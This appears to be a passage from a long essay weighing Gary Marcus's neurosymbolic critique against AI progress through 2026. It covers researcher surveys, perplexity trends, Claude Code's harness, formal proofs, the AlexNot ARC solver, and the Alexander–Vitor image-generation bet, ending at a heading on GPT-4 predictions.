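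The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of the survey's respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The question covered current approaches in general, which taken literally would include today's hybrids, but many news stories treated the result as a vote on language models. It is also unclear whether respondents would have counted reinforcement learning for reasoning, which was only a few months old in commercial models, as scaling or as something new.

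Just over 55 per cent of the respondents chose to answer the questions about reasoning. Asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, about 62 per cent said half or more, including 25 per cent who said three-quarters or more, and the remaining 38 per cent said a quarter or less. This was strong support for Marcus's side. But only 24 per cent thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and only 37 per cent thought that it must guarantee correct results. Evidently many respondents expected reasoning to need symbols in practice but did not consider them part of its definition.

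The sample skews both results. The questions about reasoning were optional, and people interested enough to answer them are more likely to work on the topic. It was relevant to the research of 79 per cent of those who answered. Company researchers, who had seen the newest models and had the most money at stake in them, were a minority. The headline of Landymore's article, "Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End", goes further than the survey question, because an approach can fall short of AGI and still be very valuable.

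The survey is a useful record of opinion in early 2025, and it shows that Marcus was not isolated. It is already somewhat dated as a forecast, because the respondents answered before Opus 4.5 and the events of 2026. According to The Decoder, the weaknesses the panel identified included long-term planning, continual learning and keeping a structured memory of events. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, but continual learning was still a problem in September 2026, when O'Neill described models that lose older abilities after hundreds of small updates.

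### The gains of 2026

Cotra and Denain estimate that in February 2026 the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models began to fall by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster than before. Mowshowitz dates the change to GPT-5.3 and calls the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. An internal model is better still. Working on their own, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46 per cent in October, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

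Pachocki argues that AI's intelligence has come all along from pretraining, which trains a predictor on a very large body of data. In his view, most of the techniques that appear to give AI particular abilities are "*harnessing*" that intelligence. Raschka similarly argues that pretraining gives the model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it.

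This can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 while their log-perplexity hardly changed. Log-perplexity also doesn't capture the effect of longer thinking, because according to OpenAI, writing out the steps does not reduce a model's perplexity.

The best attempt to put a number on the rest is Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured how well each underlying base model predicted text written after its training, and then fitted a formula of the form

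score = a + b·L + c·t,

where the score is the finished model's result on a broad index of capabilities, L is the base model's log-perplexity and t is the release date. The coefficient c shows how much models improve each year when their pretraining is equally good. It came to 6.9 points. The best open-weight models as a group were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the pace came from something other than better prediction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75.

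By that estimate, pretraining and everything else contributed roughly equally. The estimate does not separate reinforcement learning from longer thinking or other post-training. It also leaves out the step from ordinary language models to reasoning models, because all 19 models were already reasoning models, so it probably understates what reasoning contributed after 2023. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' closed models. It does help answer one of Ord's objections, that recent models look better on OpenAI's test because their developers train them on more code, since Ivanov got much the same result with web text as with code.

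Scale accounts for only part of even the progress that came from pretraining. The published curve plots loss against time, and loss can fall because developers used more computing power or because they used it more efficiently. A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus argues that efficiency gains are a very large part of what is now speeding up AI research. Pachocki expects there could be an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would go beyond building larger versions of the same models. Raschka would like to see the same plot with computing power on the horizontal axis. Testing the scaling hypothesis requires that plot, because the steep line of 2026 could otherwise reflect either scale or new ideas.

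As of December 2026, the claim that deep learning had run out of progress is wrong, and so is the claim that enlarging GPT-3 would have been enough. Researchers at the companies mostly argue about how soon the present approach, with further improvements, will overtake people. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, told Patel that AI might surpass the best human experts at all computer-based intellectual work within three or four years. He also described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then seems dull as they get used to it. He thought this cycle might repeat more often than expected because models still lack judgement in research and engineering.

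Marcus has shifted his emphasis to money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, he stresses the cost of training, the lack of profits and the studies in which companies see no return on their spending. He allows that "there is an argument that things are improving" on reliability, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing. He may well be right, but this is a claim about prices and competition, and AI companies could lose a fortune even if their systems reasoned perfectly well.

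## Whether language models that use tools count as neurosymbolic

By 2025 the leading companies were connecting their language models to ordinary programs. Marcus, who was also arguing that scaling had failed, took this as proof that the field had adopted the hybrids he had been calling for. People disagree about whether a network that calls a program is the kind of system Marcus had described, and so whether its success supports his position, but few dispute that the programs help.

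### The code interpreter

In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) claimed that two of DeepMind's mathematics systems were neurosymbolic. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, published in July 2025, Marcus (2025) extended the claim to language models in everyday use.

Marcus's main example is the code interpreter, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023. The model writes a short Python program, an ordinary interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output before continuing its answer. In one of his cases, o3 had to draw 60 pieces of fruit, and its program set the number of rows to 6 and the number of columns to 10. A loop over that grid draws exactly 60 pieces, and with 20 rows and 30 columns it would draw exactly 600. This is symbol manipulation, and the interpreter does it without any training.

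Marcus also compared how models make small crosswords with and without code. ChatGPT, apparently without the code interpreter, stacked START, TRACE, ACORN, REACT and TENTS in a grid and listed REACT as the fourth word down, but the letters in that column spell RCRCT. With code, o3 could build valid grids faster than Marcus could. He noted a similar difference on the Tower of Hanoi, where Apple's researchers had seen reasoning models fail. Apple had not let the models use code, and another group that did got much better results.

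François Chollet, whom Marcus quotes, thought it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic, just as AlphaGo was, because the interpreter is "a symbolic system of enormous complexity". Marcus is more cautious in his academic writing. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count code interpreters as a neurosymbolic approach but concede in a footnote that people debate whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver. A SAT solver, which works out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, does the reasoning itself, whereas a Python interpreter only carries out whatever reasoning the network has put into the program. Belle and Marcus "gloss over" this difference, though most of the dispute depends on it.

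Marcus presents the interpreter as exactly what Hinton had warned against in 2018, when Hinton told a G7 audience that progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Marcus is right that OpenAI's engineers built in the part that executes code, an interpreter that can run any program. But they did not put in a program for drawing fruit or filling crosswords, and the network had learned from data how to write the programs.

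He also says that OpenAI made the change quietly, which is unfair because the company announced the code interpreter publicly. A commenter in a discussion posted by NotInOurNames adds that OpenAI had demonstrated Codex, a model that writes programs, as early as 2021.

The essay's conclusion is more modest than its title. Marcus wrote that AI needs far more integration than "a mere bolt-on would provide" and that leaving language models at the core may be a mistake. He also wrote that "code agents" inevitably fail on more complex tasks that require reasoning, but nine months later he picked one of them as the most important advance in years.

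### What the code in Claude Code does

The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked in the spring of 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published that April, Marcus argued that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He pointed to a component called print.ts, which had 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He described it as a big IF-THEN conditional inside a deterministic loop, and said the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once.

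Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, analysed the source in much more detail. At the centre is a simple loop, which a lesson from the University of Virginia also sets out:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far.
2. If the reply asks for a tool, such as reading a file or running a command, the harness runs it.
3. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.
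4. If the reply asks for no tool, the loop ends and the user sees the answer.

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to fix a bug. The model outputs a command to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns the error message. The model uses the message to predict which line is wrong, then outputs commands to edit the code and rerun the tests. The harness ensures that commands run, blocks those the user has not permitted and limits the conversation's length. The harness contains no information about the bug, and the model selects every step towards fixing it.

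Classical AI programs used IF-THEN rules to reason about a subject. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, reached its conclusions by chaining together rules from a set of hundreds about bacteria and infections. Claude Code's conditionals, by contrast, mostly control how the software runs. Every large program has conditionals like these, including the login software that checks a ChatGPT user's password. If they are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, every language model offered to the public has been neurosymbolic from the start.

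The size of the harness is a poor guide to its importance. *Dive into Claude Code* puts the program at about 512,000 lines and classes only 1.6 per cent of it as AI decision logic and the rest as deterministic infrastructure. These figures give Marcus less support than they appear to, because they leave out the model, whose abilities are in its weights and not in lines of code.

The timing also counts against Marcus's explanation. Claude Code first came out in February 2025, but the turning point that programmers describe came that November, with the model Opus 4.5. Code agents already had loops, tools and conditionals when Marcus wrote in July that they fall apart. His later post *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* singles out "version 4.6" of Claude Code, but that is the model's version number, and the leaked harness was version 2.1.88.

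The harness still matters, because without one a model can't run a test or find out that its edit failed. The effects of the model and the harness are also hard to separate, because developers train models to work with particular harnesses. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* gives the example of OpenAI, which kept a separate version of GPT-5.3 for its own coding agent. Marcus doesn't offer the comparison needed to separate them, which would mean running an old model in the new harness and the new model in an old one.

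Marcus acknowledges in a footnote that the symbolic code is "a mess". He still called the essay a massive vindication, and on 27 May he posted that the labs' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools was "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years (Marcus, 2026). He added that people would soon forget they had ever argued otherwise. He has a point that people opposed his view, and some still did. Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and LeCun called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way networks learn.

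### Kautz's six types

Neurosymbolic researchers had a classification of hybrids well before this argument. The computer scientist Henry Kautz presented it in a lecture at the AAAI conference in 2020, and Arizona State University's *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies* (2022) lists the six types for students. The descriptions here are simplified:

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
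| 1 | A network turns symbols, such as words, into vectors and back into symbols | Machine translation |
| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo |
| 3 | A network turns raw input into symbols, and a separate program reasons about them | Answering questions about pictures |
| 4 | Symbolic rules produce the network's training data | A network trained on algebra that a program has solved |
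| 5 | Logical rules become part of the network or its training error | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | A network has a symbolic reasoner inside it | Mostly a goal in 2020 |

The classification includes even GPT-2, because its input and output are words. Marcus calls GPT-2 a pure LLM with no direct use of symbol manipulation, and Arizona State's course mostly leaves out systems of that type. In its widest sense, then, "neurosymbolic" covers the systems Marcus was criticising, so calling a system neurosymbolic is not enough to show who was right.

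Claude Code is harder to classify. In Kautz's notation, the part of a system inside the brackets is used by the part outside them, and AlphaGo is Symbolic[Neuro]. Its tree search determines which positions to examine and when to stop, and its networks only evaluate the positions they are given. Claude Code also has ordinary code that contains the loop and calls the model, but the model determines what to do next and when the job is finished. By that standard, Claude Code is closer to Neuro[Symbolic], with the tools as the symbolic part.

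It still isn't the strongest version of that last type, in which the symbolic reasoning happens inside the network. A Python interpreter runs outside the network and exchanges text with it. Training doesn't adjust the interpreter, and the network's output doesn't have to reflect the interpreter's results.

Kautz seems to count tool use as neurosymbolic. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes the subject as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools, and lists Kautz's 2025 paper "Tools Are All You Need". Marcus therefore has a respected authority's support when he calls o3 with a code interpreter neurosymbolic. But formal reasoning tools are a narrower category than harnesses, and print.ts is not obviously one of them.

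### The case against vindication

In October 2026 the researcher Andrew Lampinen argued that a network which calls a tool fulfils older connectionist ideas, and the history supports him. In 1986 Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton asked, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, how a brain that works by matching patterns could do mathematics or logic. Their example was multiplying two three-digit numbers. Hardly anyone can do this in their head, but with pencil and paper people reduce it to steps such as 3 × 2 = 6, which they recognise at once. They write down each result, look at the page and do the next step. The symbols are on the paper, and the person needs only a network that has learned to read them, write them and respond to them.

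A language model with a code interpreter fits this account well, and it also fits Browning and LeCun's view of symbols as a cultural invention. Hinton was one of the four people who proposed the account, so Marcus is wrong to describe him as hostile to any role for symbols.

However, paper is a weaker tool than Python. Someone doing long multiplication on paper still carries out every step, while an interpreter can run a million steps that the network never processes. Marcus can also accept the connectionist account of the network and still say that engineers needed a symbolic program to get reliable results. Lampinen's argument is strong evidence against the need for symbols inside the reasoner, but it doesn't refute the practical advice to give the reasoner symbolic tools.

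The entrepreneur Siqi Chen raised a different objection, about formal verification, in which a program checks a proof or a piece of software by strict rules. He argued that Marcus's claim becomes unfalsifiable if Marcus relabels this as symbolic AI. Computers are symbolic machines, so any AI that does useful work on one will eventually use a program that somebody could call symbolic. Marcus himself had noted the irony in 2020 that programmers use symbol manipulation to specify and run virtually all neural networks. If that were enough to make a network a hybrid, virtually all of them would qualify.

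Chen's objection holds for the broad claim that successful systems will contain symbols somewhere. But Marcus has made narrower claims that evidence could refute. For example, he claimed in his 2025 essay that pure LLMs cannot reliably apply algorithms, which researchers can test by running the models without tools.

### What Marcus had asked for

Some critics accuse Marcus of retreating: they say he first claimed that language models are the wrong approach, and now makes the much weaker claim that they benefit from tools. He can answer that he had already asked for hybrids in his 2018 appraisal. But the hybrids he wanted then would use deep learning for perception and symbols for inference.

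Claude Code nearly reverses the roles of the neural and symbolic parts. The network infers what is wrong with a program and plans what to do, while the symbolic tools fetch files, run commands and return the results, which is closer to perception and action. The network also chooses which tools to use, whereas in 2018 deep learning was supposed to be one of the tools.

Marcus's 2020 paper fits tool-using models better. Its first major claim was that robust AI must have the machinery of symbol manipulation "in our toolkit", and a Python interpreter meets that requirement almost literally. Marcus also predicted that within a few years many people would wonder why deep learning had tried for so long to do without such valuable tools, and developers who now routinely give agents a code interpreter may well wonder this.

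But the 2020 paper proposed three further steps, and its strongest claim was about explicit models of the world. Marcus says the first step has happened and the others will follow in time. Claude Code keeps a record of a project in files it can consult and update, but these contain text and code that the network has to interpret. They have little in common with the structured cognitive models he proposed.

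Claude Code also meets at least half of the test for a new paradigm that Marcus gave Alexander in 2022, since it uses a language model as one component of a larger system. Marcus further required a symbolic memory, which Claude Code has only if a note such as "the tests are in this folder" counts as a symbolic proposition when only a language model can use it. The industry has adopted Marcus's advice to combine networks with symbolic programs, but the networks do most of the reasoning.

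### Finding a proof and checking it

Mathematics is a good test of how much the symbolic part contributes, because finding a proof and checking one are separate jobs. Checking is usually much easier. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a minute, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes much longer. A system can use symbolic methods for either job, both or neither.

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind announced in January 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic engine to find geometry proofs. The engine starts from the facts given about a diagram and deduces everything it can, such as which angles are equal. If it can't reach the conclusion, the language model suggests adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. On 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the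 language model. GPT-4, which had to write complete proofs without an engine, solved none. DeepMind itself called the system neurosymbolic, as Belle and Marcus point out.

AlphaProof, from the same year, handled algebra and number theory. Its network proposed proof steps in Lean, which rejected any step that broke the rules and showed what was left to prove. This feedback guided the system's search through many sequences of steps, and Lean also checked the final proof. Successful proofs became training data. Together with an improved AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

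The following year's results are the best evidence against Marcus. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported solving five of the six Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score. Their models worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and human judges marked the proofs. OpenAI said its model had used no tools. Another company, Harmonic, also solved five problems that summer, with proofs written in Lean. Systems with and without a formal checker thus reached the same score. A year earlier, DeepMind's best effort had relied on Lean and a geometry engine and scored lower.

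Belle and Marcus discuss the 2024 systems but not the 2025 results. They argue that a logical solver distinct from the language model seems "unavoidable", because substituting one symbol for another is a hallmark of logical reasoning and language models struggle with it. The Olympiad sets new problems each year, so a model that solves five of them in plain text can evidently do much of this substitution without a solver. Marcus could reply that developers may have used symbolic programs to generate training data or to choose between several attempts, though this would be a much smaller role for symbols than the one he had described.

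The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 needed a symbolic checker for a different reason. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he guided the approach at first, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

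No person could check a proof of that length by reading it. Lean checks every step, so mathematicians have to confirm only that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. This is Marcus's strongest support from mathematics, because he had always valued symbols for their reliability, and here a symbolic program let people trust a network's work within a day.

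But the ideas came from Claude and Alpöge, and the only theory of prime numbers in Lean is what people and models have written there. When a mathematician writes up a proof in Lean, nobody credits Lean with the discovery. However, Lean includes small programs that fill in routine steps. Claude also probably learned of many mistakes from Lean's error messages while it was writing, so the checker may have shaped the search too, though much less than AlphaGeometry's engine shapes its proofs. The best description is that a neural network did most of the finding and a symbolic program did the checking.

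### Scores with and without tools

Marcus's 2025 essay relied on a graph from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. It showed results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, with scores rising as the model could use tools. He called it one of the most vindicating things he had ever seen. These are the figures that xAI gave for Grok 4, and OpenAI's for two of its models on a 2025 American mathematics contest, the AIME:

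| Model and test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Humanity's Last Exam | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| o3, AIME 2025 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| o4-mini, AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Access to Python cut o4-mini's error rate on the contest problems from 7.3 to 0.5 per cent, but the network alone solved more than nine in ten of them.

Grok 4's improvement is harder to interpret because its tools included web search. Looking up a fact may help a lot with an obscure question, but it isn't the kind of exact operation over variables that Marcus had in mind. The graph does not show how much of the gain came from code.

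Formal solvers seem to help most when a chain of reasoning is long. In one set of experiments, models that wrote out their reasoning did well on deductions of up to about five steps. On synthetic problems with 14 to 17 steps, they kept 62.2 per cent of their accuracy, while models that passed the deduction to a solver kept 76.7 per cent. This gap would be expected if networks make occasional slips and solvers make none. Accuracy still fell with a solver, presumably because the model must first translate the problem correctly. Belle and Marcus make the same point about word problems, where tools had given mixed results because the models lacked the common sense to turn the story into the right calculation.

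Lower energy use is another reason to use symbols. Marcus reports that a hybrid system built by Timothy Duggan and colleagues used nearly two orders of magnitude less energy than its neural competitor. He concedes that they designed it for one kind of task, while a general system would have to work out on its own what each task needs.

### AlexNot

Researchers can also remove the network and test a purely symbolic program. Nicky Case and Nora Danger did this in 2026 with AlexNot. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that Chollet and colleagues designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, each before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so neither a programmer nor a training set can supply the answers in advance.

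Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It scores candidates on how many errors they make and how complicated they are, because a simple program that fits the examples is more likely to be the real rule. It then varies the best candidates and repeats the process, much like evolution. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search towards basic concepts such as movement, counting and sameness.

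AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public test set, or 13.33 per cent. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. Entries in the 2025 contest cost about 20 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, so Case and Danger's claim to be over 5,000 times cheaper is correct. Their claim that AlexNot is on a par with the contest's top three is less reliable, because those entries were tested on a private set of puzzles, whereas anyone can look at the public set while designing a program.

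Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. NVARC had trained on large amounts of synthetic data, and it adjusts its weights to each new puzzle before answering. The combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, and Case and Danger concluded that neural and symbolic methods together are better than either alone. The available scores are for different sets of puzzles:

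| System | Score | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot alone | 13.33% | Public |
| NVARC alone | 24.03% | Private |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Semi-private |

NVARC's score comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the live leaderboard uses the semi-private set and the final ranking uses the private one. Each has 120 puzzles, so the gap of 7.5 percentage points is about nine puzzles. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly one time in five. The result is promising, but a fair test would run NVARC with and without AlexNot on the same puzzles.

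AlexNot is nevertheless closer than Claude Code to what Marcus asked for in 2018, because its symbolic part works out the rule itself. Case and Danger offer AlexNot to demonstrate what symbolic methods could add, but they do not want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI. Claude models helped them write the code, so neural networks contributed to AlexNot even though none runs inside it.

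## Bets and predictions that have been decided

Several people in the debates made forecasts with deadlines, and both sides got some of them wrong. Such forecasts should be easier to settle than whether a language model with tools counts as neurosymbolic, which depends partly on how one defines the word. The most carefully specified forecast was a bet about compositionality in image generators, meaning whether they can combine the parts of a scene in the way a sentence describes.

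### The tests of DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tested it on 14 captions designed to probe suspected weaknesses, generating ten images for each. Five of the captions produced at least one image that matched the caption fully, but none produced ten.

DALL-E 2's images usually contained the right objects but often related them wrongly. One caption described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every image had a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right. The model's common sense was also inconsistent. It drew a maple tree in January without leaves, which Marcus and his co-authors had expected to be hard. But when the caption said that an old man was talking to his parents, no image showed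 two people older than him. Half of the oil paintings of a couple caught in the rain "with no umbrellas" included an umbrella.

Marcus and colleagues pointed out that how to score these results depends on what the images are for. An artist who wants one good picture can judge DALL-E 2 by the best of the ten images, but a system that people trust with their safety has to meet a much higher standard. Most of the later argument about the bet was over which of these standards to use.

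That October, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus extended the tests to eight features of grammar, including passives, word order, comparatives and negation (*DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*, 2022). They found that DALL-E 2 did not handle these features reliably.

### The horse and the astronaut

The best-known example in this argument, a horse riding an astronaut, was not one of the 14 captions. It reversed a picture OpenAI had used to publicise DALL-E 2, which showed an astronaut riding a horse. When Google announced its own image generator, Imagen, in May 2022, it credited the system with a deep understanding of language. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus pointed to four attempts by Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut, all of them wrong. Google would not let him try the system himself, so he relied on images that other people had published.

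Several researchers defended Imagen. One suggested that it had refused the request out of a kind of common sense, and another that it had learned which arrangements of things are usual. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, found a more explicit wording that produced the right picture. Marcus argued that this disproved all the excuses, because it showed that Imagen could draw the scene and so the fault had to lie in how it connected the words to the image.

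He was right about where the fault lay, because "a horse riding an astronaut" has only one meaning. Rewording had been a more reasonable defence of GPT-3, since many of the stories it failed to continue sensibly were ambiguous. But Neyshabur's result does not rule out the explanation that the system defaults to usual arrangements. A system with a strong bias towards people riding horses could get the short phrase wrong and still handle a longer, more explicit one correctly.

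Marcus also expected the problem to last, because generators like Imagen and DALL-E 2 took in a caption as a string of words without working out its grammatical structure. He thought it "wishful thinking" to expect such systems to be fully sensitive to syntax.

### Alexander against Vitor

Scott Alexander had written that DALL-E 2's confusions would probably disappear after "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor objected that understanding a caption requires an internal model of the world. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", he wrote, meaning that it would be as hard as building human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best image generator of the day, which Alexander could choose, prompts for these five pictures:

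- in stained glass, a woman in a library who has a raven on her shoulder, with a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox that wears lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

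The generator would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one image was "correct in every particular" for at least three of the five prompts. Gwern would judge if the bettors disagreed. Some generators refused to draw people, so the prompts could use robots instead.

This rule sets a strict standard for each image, but a generator can pass while rarely meeting it. If each image has a one in ten chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, and the chance of passing three or more of the five prompts is about 77 per cent. Such a generator would therefore probably win Alexander the bet. A win would show that a generator could sometimes compose such scenes, which is a weaker ability than the one Vitor had said was hard to achieve.

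In September 2022, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A Google employee had run the prompts on Imagen for him, and he thought it had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Parti, another Google model, passed two prompts in his judgment and got a third right in its eleventh image, one more than the bet allowed. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none.

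Many of Alexander's readers thought he had judged Imagen too generously. Edwin Chen ran Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data and assess AI systems, and he asked ten of these workers to judge each image. Nine of the ten accepted the best picture of the cat. They split evenly over the llama, because some took the object at its rear for a globe. None of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral, and most of the balls looked more orange than red. Surge AI concluded that only the cat had clearly passed. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

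Before he did so, Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, attacked the claim on statistical grounds, arguing that five prompts were a tiny sample, that ten attempts at each were generous, and that Alexander had tried several generators and relied on the best result. Marcus preferred a benchmark called Winoground, which asks a model to match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People got about 90 per cent right, and none of the models its creators tested did much better than chance. Google had not responded to requests to test Imagen on it.

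These are good reasons not to conclude that Imagen understood compositionality, and Alexander accepted that Marcus had made useful points about how much to infer from five examples. They are weaker objections to the bet, which explicitly allowed ten attempts and the best available generator. Marcus also compared the result to flipping a penny five times, but a generator that arranged objects at random would get far fewer than half of these scenes right. Alexander also objected to the word "snooker", saying that Google had not approached him and that he had gone around begging for someone to run his prompts.

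Forecasters on Metaculus also expected a quick win, giving a 90 per cent chance that a generator would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023 (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, 2022), but none did. When Surge AI retested the prompts in January 2024, DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine images out of ten and also passed on the farmer prompt, but the llama still had no bell on its tail and the raven had no key in its mouth.

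Alexander had also guessed in *My Bet* that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger "but otherwise basically no different", and that it would solve all of these problems. DALL-E 3 came out on schedule and solved two of the five. Marcus and Davis cite a larger study by Colin Conwell and colleagues, which found that DALL-E 3 had systematic trouble with relations and numbers.

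| Images from | Generator | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | none |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | cat, llama, farmer |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | cat |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | cat, farmer |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | cat, llama, farmer |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | all five |

On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got all five right. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. According to Alexander, GPT-4o produced each winning image on its first try. A generator that was right half the time would have only about a 3 per cent chance of doing that (0.5⁵), so GPT-4o was far more reliable on these prompts than the bet required.

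### What GPT-4o still got wrong

Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he objected to the larger claim in Alexander's post, that AI had mastered compositionality in images. The five prompts had been public for three years, so OpenAI could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Marcus wrote a new prompt with five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed on four consecutive attempts. In the first, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle still had a wheel.

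Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of GPT-4o's success, because Marcus also found that it could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That scene was new and about as complicated as the ones in the bet. GPT-4o could not yet handle a longer list of requirements. In an example from his own post, Alexander asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder, reading a newspaper that announced his victory. Most of these elements came from the original prompts, but GPT-4o could not get the whole picture right. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, but admitted he could not prove the comparison was correct.

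*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) is the most useful check because it repeated old tests on a new system. Davis used 17 requests that he and Marcus had first tried on DALL-E 2 in autumn 2022. He allowed three attempts at each and explained the mistake after every failure. ChatGPT had failed 11 of the 17 in November 2024, and GPT-4o failed four in July 2025. GPT-4o could draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. It still could not draw an aeroplane with an eagle's wings in place of its own, or a bicycle frame with no wheels but an unbroken chain. When Davis asked for a coffee cup full of holes, it drew the cup filled with coffee. ChatGPT correctly explained in writing why such a cup would leak, but the next picture had the same fault.

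Image generators took longer to draw a horse riding an astronaut. In *It's like déjà vu all over again*, Marcus got the picture from Google's Gemini only after a long series of corrected prompts. In June 2025, the month in which Alexander won his bet, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed to put the horse on top in all four attempts. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The prompt described that stack in one plain sentence and asked for chaos in a second. One picture cannot show how often the generator succeeds, but this request contained three unlikely relations, while Imagen had failed at a request with one.

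Marcus had expected image generators to struggle with syntax as long as they lacked a step for working out sentence structure. GPT-4o's results count against that argument, since nobody is known to have built such a step into it. They are weaker evidence for scale alone, because GPT-4o is a language model that also produces images rather than an enlarged DALL-E 2. Of Alexander's two guesses in 2022 about what would fix the problem, a better language model has held up and a bigger DALL-E has not.

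### Seven predictions for GPT-4

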